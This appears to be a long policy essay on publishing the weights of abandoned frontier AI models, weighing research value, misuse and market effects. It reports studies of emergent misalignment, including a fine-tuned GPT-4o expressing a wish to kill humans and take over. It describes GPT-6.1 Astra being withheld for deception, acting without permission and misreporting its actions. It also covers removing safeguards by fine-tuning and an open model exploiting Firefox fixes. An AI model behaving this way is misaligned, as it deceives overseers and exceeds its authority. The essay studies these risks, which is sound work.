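A slightly better large model could still matter for distillation. If nobody were training new large models, developers of small ones would have no better teacher to wait for, and this one might improve many small models. Its running costs would also be less of a disadvantage than Grok 2.5's are now, because no cheaper model of equal ability would be coming.

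## What safety research gains from released weights

Safety researchers can often use an outdated model to study why AI models misbehave and how to prevent it, because its faults can be as instructive as a newer model's. Some experiments need only a hosted service, and existing open-weight models cover most of those that need the weights. An abandoned frontier model would therefore help most if it had something existing models lack, such as a published training history or an unusual defect.

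### Which experiments need weights

A single transcript can prove that a model can lie to a user, and anyone with access to a chatbot can produce one. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of proof, but they consider them adequate only in principle for measuring how often a model lies, because the developer would have to keep the version fixed.

Researchers need to look inside a model to find out why it lies. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. With the weights, researchers can record the activations and test whether changing them changes the answer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations they recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well a model would behave on particular questions afterwards. This can't be done through a service that returns only text.

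Researchers who fine-tune a model with released weights can save checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training, and use them to find out when a fault appears. Customers who fine-tune a closed model may not get these checkpoints. Checkpoints from the original training are available only if the developer publishes them too.

The table extends Michaelov and colleagues' classification to these cases.

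| Experiment | With a hosted service | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a model can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how often it does so | Only while the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Only if the developer allows it | Yes |
| Find out when a fault appears during fine-tuning | Only if the developer supplies checkpoints | Yes |
| Read or change its activations | No | Yes |
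| Trace a fault to the original training | No | Only with training data or early checkpoints |
| Repeat a result years later | Only if the developer keeps the version | Yes, with the same software |

The last row matters a good deal in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Grok 3, which xAI promised to publish but apparently hasn't, appears in 69 of the papers. xAI retired it, on average, six months after they came out, so outsiders can no longer repeat that work, which is one of the better reasons to publish its weights.

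Released weights remove only one obstacle to reproducing studies, however. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat 69 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's services. Only two were even partly reproducible. Retired models were the only cause of failure specific to commercial AI, and the other causes affect software research in general.

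Researchers who rely on a hosting company can also lose access to an open-weight model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study disappeared from the hosting service within three months, including Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B. Researchers could still run Gemma themselves, but only if they had the hardware and skill.

### Downloadable but not usable

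*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money a model needs), technical usability (the skills and tools needed to work with it) and utility (what people can get out of it, which depends on factors such as its languages and documentation).

The cost of hardware alone would exclude many small laboratories from running frontier models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, needs at least eight H100 GPUs at one byte per weight, and twelve at its original precision with the longest input it accepts. At early-2025 prices of about $25,000 each, the GPUs would cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not including the servers.

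Renting eight H100s, at about $530 a day, is more realistic. But retraining all of the model's weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 41 H100s and would cost about $2,700 a day. Most academic groups instead use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Released weights can be hard to use for safety research. To study a model's activations, researchers usually need tools built for that particular model, and these exist mainly for popular small models. A newly released frontier model would come without them unless its developer had built and published some. Researchers also depend on the developer to document the model. Grok 2.5, for example, came with no information on its training data.

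A laboratory with two researchers and a modest grant could download an abandoned frontier model and prompt it for a few days, but probably could not analyze its internals. The laboratory would learn more from a small model with good tools.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that it expressed a willingness to kill humans and a desire to take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour caused by narrow training on bad examples.

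The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a larger set of prompts and confirmed the effect. Deception increased the most, by 23 percentage points.

A fine-tuning service was enough to discover emergent misalignment, but explaining it required access to the model's activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had that access at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme.

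The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful fine-tuning, tested the 1,000 most promising, and selected ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They called the most powerful one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. They also found that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, training on another 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment.

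### The same effect in open models

Outsiders could not check the toxic persona in GPT-4o, but they could look for a similar one in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four models of 7 to 27 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders for all four, including the Gemma Scope collection for Google's Gemma models.

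Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good answers in the same field. They asked both copies eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, and those trained on good answers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

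They then looked for features that were more or less active in the harmful copy than in the good one. This comparison cancels out changes that come merely from training on, say, medical text. From the features that differed most, they selected 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection, such as sarcasm, manipulation or refusal. To test whether a feature actually caused misalignment, they added it to the activations of a well-behaved copy:

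**h′ = h + αd**

Here h is the activations at one layer of the model, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α is the strength of the change. Too large an α makes the model incoherent, so the researchers looked for the value that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10% or less.

About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, while features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. The selected feature with the strongest effect was one in Gemma 3 27B that responds to people trying to talk a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues consider this feature similar to OpenAI's toxic persona.

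The method also worked in reverse. The Llama model has a feature connected with describing itself as an assistant, and strengthening that feature reduced misaligned answers in the medical copy from 23% to under 2%.

Vetter and colleagues could not determine from the weights where these features came from. Because the developers had not published their training data, the researchers searched a million web pages from another project's open collection. The pages that most activated the harmful features were often about villains, domination and abuse. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the four models were trained on those pages, so the search can only suggest what kind of text may have formed the features.

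Open models also let researchers see when the misalignment begins. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them on insecure code and saved a checkpoint about every five steps. One copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40, and its misalignment appeared only after that. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They had no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they tried slower training, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

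### Whether findings carry over to other models

If emergent misalignment worked the same way in every model, researchers could study it in a small, old one and apply the results to the newest ones. The evidence from the three main comparisons is mixed.

| Study | Open models tested | Fine-tuning examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12, up to 671 billion weights | Insecure code | Consistent misalignment in 2 models, inconsistent in 3 |
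| Vetter and colleagues | 4, from 7 to 27 billion | Harmful medical, legal and security answers | Misalignment in all 4 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8, from 4 to 70 billion | 13 different datasets | From almost none to severe |

In the third study, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their score is:

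**Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)**

A model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning it has moved halfway from its starting point to the worst possible result.

Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights scored almost the same, at 0.217 and 0.220. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored lowest, at 0.079 and 0.001.

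The evidence that newer models resist emergent misalignment is weak. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the added LoRA weights reached the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have had less effect on it than on the others. Ministral's high score may also be partly misleading, because the model lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, and a less able model gives more wrong answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they cannot tell how much the scores would vary from run to run.

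The studies also had different results on model size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67) and that only models above 200 billion weights were consistently misaligned. The results differ partly because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion weights.

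The results also depend on the fine-tuning examples. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues' models gave practically no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Bad advice has a stronger effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after insecure code but about 42% after bad medical advice. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used medical examples themselves, they found an even stronger correlation with size, 0.90, so the disagreement remains.

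*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that another study of open models found rates of emergent misalignment well below 1%, and concludes that the effect is far less universal than the original result suggested.

The mechanism behind misalignment seems to carry over between models better than its rate does. OpenAI's researchers found a toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues found a similar one in a much smaller model from another company. In Qwen and Gemma 2, however, weakening the feature that most effectively caused misalignment did not reliably remove it.

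Interpretability researchers rarely check whether what they find in one model holds in others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who identify a mechanism in GPT-2 Small usually do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in another copy of GPT-2 Small trained from a different random start. Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features from different random starts. However, one study the paper discusses found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across model sizes and checkpoints.

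Researchers can thus reasonably use an old or small model to develop a method or form a hypothesis, but a developer that wants to know how a new model will behave still has to test that model.

### What an abandoned frontier model would add

A large abandoned model could help test Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold of 200 billion weights, which rests on three models, two of them versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. But researchers can already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are both far above the threshold. The main obstacle to testing them is the cost of GPUs, which publishing another large model would not reduce.

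A documented training history would be more valuable. Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers spend too much effort describing finished models and too little finding out how their behaviour developed. In one example they cite, a model's early checkpoints were better than smaller finished models at predicting which passages it would have memorised by the end of training. Pythia and OLMo models come with published training histories, but both are much smaller than frontier models.

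A developer that publishes an abandoned model could include its training checkpoints, if it kept them. A hundred checkpoints of a model the size of Grok 2.5 would take up about 50 terabytes, which is inconvenient but not expensive to store. They would remain useful after better models appeared, because researchers would use them to study how training works. The training data would be harder to publish, for the same legal reasons that hinder a sale of the weights, but even a good description of it would help.

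An abandoned model might also offer a defect that arose by accident. In the experiments above, researchers deliberately made the models misbehave. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Astra came from a serious attempt to build a good product, but OpenAI withheld it for deception and for exceeding its authority.

### The case for studying GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has described the defects only in general terms. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

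These faults may be a side effect of making the model less "lazy". If training a model not to give up also makes it ignore limits, that would matter to every company that builds AI agents. Researchers could test this by comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, as Vetter and colleagues compared harmful and good copies of a model. They could also check whether the model's activations correctly represent its actions when its report of them is false. If so, a developer might be able to build a lie detector that works on ordinary products.

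Deliberately misaligned models may be poor substitutes for GPT-6.1 Astra. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. GPT-6.1 Astra seems more like these models than like one that wants to take over the world.

The results would also apply to models that people will use. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*). This makes the research more valuable, but OpenAI is less likely to publish the weights as a result.

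Outside researchers working under OpenAI's supervision could run all of these experiments if they had the weights of both Astra models, so publishing the weights isn't strictly necessary.

The best argument for publishing the weights is that researchers would not need OpenAI's permission to study the model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models without seeking a developer's approval, and their results suggested that a well-known finding is much less general than it had seemed. A company that chooses who may study its model could turn away critics or misjudge who has the best ideas. Solaiman and colleagues warn that selecting researchers by priority fields may exclude unforeseen contributions. The company could also end access before anyone else had checked the results.

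Researchers can still learn a lot about models whose weights are unpublished. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona in weights that the company has never released. Outside testers can also find dangerous behaviour in a closed model. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

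If GPT-6.1 Astra is as large as other frontier models, few laboratories have the hardware to fine-tune it or study its activations, and a supervised access programme could probably admit most of those that do. Small laboratories might benefit more from supervised access than from downloading the weights if OpenAI provided the computers.

Supervised access would be enough only if researchers could read and change the model's activations, fine-tune it, and run the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, and if they were allowed to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI does not seem to have offered outsiders this kind of access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

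With those conditions, supervised access is the better choice for GPT-6.1 Astra, because most of the research benefit comes from a few well-equipped groups and nobody could withdraw the weights once they were published. The case for publication is stronger for Grok 3. The public used it for over a year, and the people who might want to repeat work on it are spread across many hospitals and universities. They may need it at any time over the next decade, and xAI is unlikely to run a supervised programme that long for a model it no longer sells.

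## Misuse of weights that cannot be recalled

Criminals can download an abandoned model as easily as safety researchers can. If equally capable open-weight models are already available, a late release probably adds very little to what criminals can do. The risk is greater when the model is unusually good at something dangerous, such as attacking software. If the developer misjudged the risk, nobody can recall the weights.

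### What the developer gives up

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, correct faults and withdraw the model altogether. A developer can do none of this with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models from 2025. After outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. AISI calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

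Many safeguards are separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and someone who runs the model can leave them out. The tendency to refuse is trained into the weights, but further training can remove it. Anthropic altered a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to refuse less and found that it still did most of its normal work, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

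Some models already have weak safeguards when they are released. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attack programs, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that within nine days of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards.

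Misuse of open weights has already done serious harm in at least one field. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### When no developer remains

After publishing a model, a developer that still exists can warn users about a fault, release a corrected version, ask hosting sites to delete harmful derivatives and enforce its licence. Determined criminals will ignore these measures, but most ordinary users and hosting companies won't. If Larkfield, the hypothetical bankrupt company, published its model and then dissolved, a researcher who found that the model gave out dangerous instructions could report it only to the hosting site.

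A bankrupt company is also less able to test its model before release. A realistic test measures what the model could do after a skilled attacker had retrained it. Running one takes specialists, computers and some knowledge of the training data. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test before release. If prosperous companies skip it, a trustee who has to save money for creditors is unlikely to pay for it. A foundation that bought the weights could commission the test and decide not to publish them if the results were bad.

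### How much a late release adds

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds, is the difference between two outcomes:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

Suppose a fraudster uses Larkfield's model to write convincing emails. If he would otherwise have used another open-weight model that writes them just as well, he would have stolen the same amount without Larkfield's model, so the marginal risk is zero.

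The earlier formula for a model's lead, L − g − d (open lag, minus months behind the frontier at completion, minus release delay), roughly shows when this applies. A negative result means better open models were already available. Grok 2.5 had a negative result, so its release probably gave criminals almost nothing.

OpenAI considered more than marginal risk when it decided to release gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

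*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) explains why a developer should consider a model's absolute level of dangerous capability as well as how much its release adds. If five companies each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of some dangerous skill, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 15 points. Releasing an overtaken model does not contribute to this problem, because it does not raise the highest available score.

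### Strength in one field

A model can be stronger in a dangerous field than its overall ranking suggests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Open rivals may also take longer to catch up in such a field. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by 6 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 4 months overall.

Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model five months after completing it. Its overall lead over other open models is 4 − 0 − 5 = −1 month, so ordinary users can already download something better. Its lead in hacking is between 6 − 0 − 5 = 1 month and 7 − 0 − 5 = 2 months, so criminals would have the best downloadable hacking tool for another month or two. If the model had been two months ahead of the frontier in hacking when the developer finished it, criminals would have that advantage for three or four months. Anyone who judges a late release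 by its marginal risk should therefore compare the model with other open models separately in each dangerous field.

Further training can also make old weights more capable after their release, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to Z.ai's own figures in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anyone who judged the danger of the GLM-5.2 weights by their June score would have underestimated by more than half what they could score after further training.

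Z.ai is a large developer, and few criminals could pay for that much training. Improving the software around a model costs less. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes its engineers' recent success in finding flaws partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them. A criminal could apply similar methods to a model that is several years old.

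Better tools increase the harm an old model can do, but a malicious user could also apply them to the newest open model. They therefore increase the old model's marginal risk only if they improve it more than they improve competing models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The gpt-oss study is the most thorough published attempt to measure the worst an open-weight model could do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

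Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology version did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below the High level. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. Extra training hardly improved the hacking version, and no version completed any simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models and that its marginal risk was small.

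OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Giving the extra training only to gpt-oss worked against that interest, because it made the model look more dangerous relative to its open rivals than it was. However, the researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model.

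The results also apply only to models of that generation, so a developer would have to repeat the test before releasing a more capable model.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's test scores may be a poor guide to what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that measured this directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves techniques involved in building a virus, practising on a type not known to cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

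Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

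Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 14% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants were beginners, and trained biologists might gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a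 worst-case estimate.

The trial tested older models, so its result applies better to old weights than to new ones. Participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and, from early August, GPT-5. Grok 3 scored well below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so if xAI published its weights now, they would probably not help a novice much more than the models in the trial did. That is only a guess, because the index doesn't measure skill in biology. The trial provides hardly any reassurance about a model that a developer shelved in late 2026.

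### GLM 5.3 and the Firefox fixes

The most worrying recent evidence comes from hacking. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it delivers them to users, so for a while anyone can read about a flaw that most copies of the browser still have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3 could exploit this gap.

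Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. After an initial instruction, the model worked without help for up to 48 hours. It produced a working attack for each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

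Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary experiments. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed, although they think they might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

Anthropic's tests suggest that open models acquired this level of skill only recently. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, did so in 56, and a difference that small could be chance. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, which may be why the 12% success rate it measured is so far below Z.ai's 54.4%. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of the tasks, and GLM-5.2 never did.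 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

If ExploitBench is a fair guide, publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in May would have given criminals capabilities they could not download elsewhere. Publishing them in September would have added much less, so the date of a release can matter as much as the model.

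The Firefox experiment doesn't measure the marginal risk of an overtaken model, because GLM 5.3 was the leading open model for hacking on Epoch AI's index and Ament and colleagues didn't try the same attacks with older open models. They also didn't need the weights. They paid to use the model through hosting services, and no provider refused, including Z.ai. Hosting services could still start blocking such requests, but nobody can block them on a downloaded copy.

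### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Users can remove filters and refusals, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues survey these, and the table shows which ones a developer could still apply to an abandoned model.

| Safeguard | Possible on a finished model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | No, the developer would have to train the model again | Unclear effect on skills with both good and bad uses |
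| Refusal training | Yes | Further training easily removes it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Yes | Determined attackers still overcome it |
| False beliefs about dangerous procedures | Yes | Unreliable, with side effects on other knowledge |
| Watermark in the weights | Yes | Helps trace copies but does not prevent misuse |
| Staged release | Yes, if someone can run the service | Control ends at publication |

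Filtering means removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues think it works best for whole areas of science. In one study they discuss, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. It is less promising for hacking, because defending a computer requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A model that never learned about a biological threat can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

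OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. But when Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction, they found little difference in biology. Halving the data may have been too mild. A developer has to filter before training, because filtering afterwards would mean paying for most of the project again, which no company would do for a model it had abandoned.

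Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Its developers often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge, which would also reduce the benefit of releasing it.

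In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a limited group and watches what they do. Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it offered the model through its own services but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of attacking software. Despite Z.ai's work on the safeguards, the model never refused in the Firefox experiment.

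A staged release is still useful if the developer is willing to cancel publication. A developer that has already sold access to a model has in effect completed the first stage. xAI served Grok 3 for over a year and could check its records for attempts at misuse before publishing the weights. A company that never launched its model has no such records, and a bankrupt one may lack the money to run the service long enough to collect them.

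More technical forms of partial release also need a company that stays in business. A developer can publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but the published part stops working when the servers shut down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. A developer can also encrypt the model so that nobody else can prepare inputs for it. Current systems can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Grok 2.5 is thousands of times larger.

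A developer with a finished model can make misuse somewhat slower or easier to trace, but cannot reliably prevent it. The decision to publish should therefore depend on what the model can do without any safeguards.

### Whether harms outlast benefits

The harms of a release may last longer than its benefits. The benefits depend on the model's rank, because users drop a model when a better one appears. An attacker needs only a model that can beat the target's defences, and that model will still beat the same defences when it ranks fiftieth.

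This comparison counts a benefit only while the user has no better alternative, but counts a harm even when the thief has one. If a better hacking model is available to download, the thief can switch to it as easily as the law firm that used Larkfield's model can switch to a better one. If both are judged by the same standard, the benefit and the harm of a release shrink as open rivals catch up, although the harm may last a few months longer in a field where they catch up more slowly.

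Defences against hacking also improve. Mozilla fixed a previously unknown flaw used in the Firefox experiment on October 27. It is also changing how it publishes fixes so that attackers have fewer clues at any one time, according to Thomas in *Firefox*. Defenders can use closed models more capable than any that criminals can download. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, available only to selected security specialists, found 81 critical Firefox flaws that several generations of earlier models had missed. A model published today would therefore have fewer flaws to find in next year's Firefox.

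But each new version of a program can include new fixes that an old model can read. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, it turned 8 of them into working attacks. An old model with the same skill could try this again every week, as long as fixes were still published before users received them.

Many people are also slow to install updates. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks exploit known flaws that organisations have not yet fixed because they have to test updates and sometimes shut systems down to install them. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after shipping the fix, to protect people who have not updated. An old model may therefore remain useful for attacking a hospital's neglected server long after it has stopped being useful against an up-to-date browser.

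Harms are most likely to outlast benefits where defences improve slowly and newer open models are safer than old ones. Suppose that from 2027 all leading open developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, and that filtering works. An unfiltered model from 2026 would soon be obsolete for writing contracts and code, but it could remain the best downloadable model for a biological attack for many years. Its release would still add little risk if other unfiltered models of equal skill were already public. If it was better at biology than all of them, the added risk would persist long after most users had stopped using it.

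Image generators may have the same problem. An old generator that can produce abusive pictures will always be able to, and better security elsewhere doesn't change that. If newer generators refuse more reliably or never learned to make such pictures, offenders have a reason to keep the old one.

Some benefits, such as being able to repeat old experiments, last just as long. Delaying publication does little to reduce them, because a hospital that wants to repeat a Grok 3 study in 2030 doesn't need the weights until then. A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers could therefore withhold the weights until other open models match it in every dangerous field. The delay would mainly prevent everyday uses, which would have lasted only a few months. If rivals began filtering their training data, their open models might never match it in biology, and the developer would have good reason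 to keep the weights private. Waiting would be harder for a bankrupt company, because someone has to store the weights securely and retest the model as others improve.

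## Effects on competition and investment

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough GPUs can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers save money and new firms can build on the model, but companies that sell similar closed models may find it harder to recover what they spent on training. A single release from a failed project would probably change little, because most of these effects come from developers that keep publishing new models.

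### How hosts push prices down

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed records from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers one connection to hundreds of models and, by default, favours the cheaper hosts of each. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 there. Five providers sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, had 16 hosts that set their own prices, so customers could switch to a cheaper host without changing models. Weighted by use, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86.

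Nagle and Yue attribute this gap mainly to competition between hosts, but their direct evidence is modest. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, with a correlation of only −0.23. Some closed models may also cost more to run, but their developers don't publish those costs.

By late November 2026, more than 40 hosts on OpenRouter offered the latest version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Customers paid about one cent per million input tokens, while DeepSeek charges 15 cents, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Competition explains only part of that discount, because much of it comes from caching, which lets a host reuse text it has already processed.

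An abandoned model brings these benefits only if several companies host it. xAI's page for Grok 2.5 listed no companies hosting it, so price competition never started.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, is the best-documented case of a company building on someone else's weights. It sold access to Claude and GPT models through Cursor while competing with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools. Both rivals offered cheap flat-rate plans, which left Anysphere little freedom to set Cursor's prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

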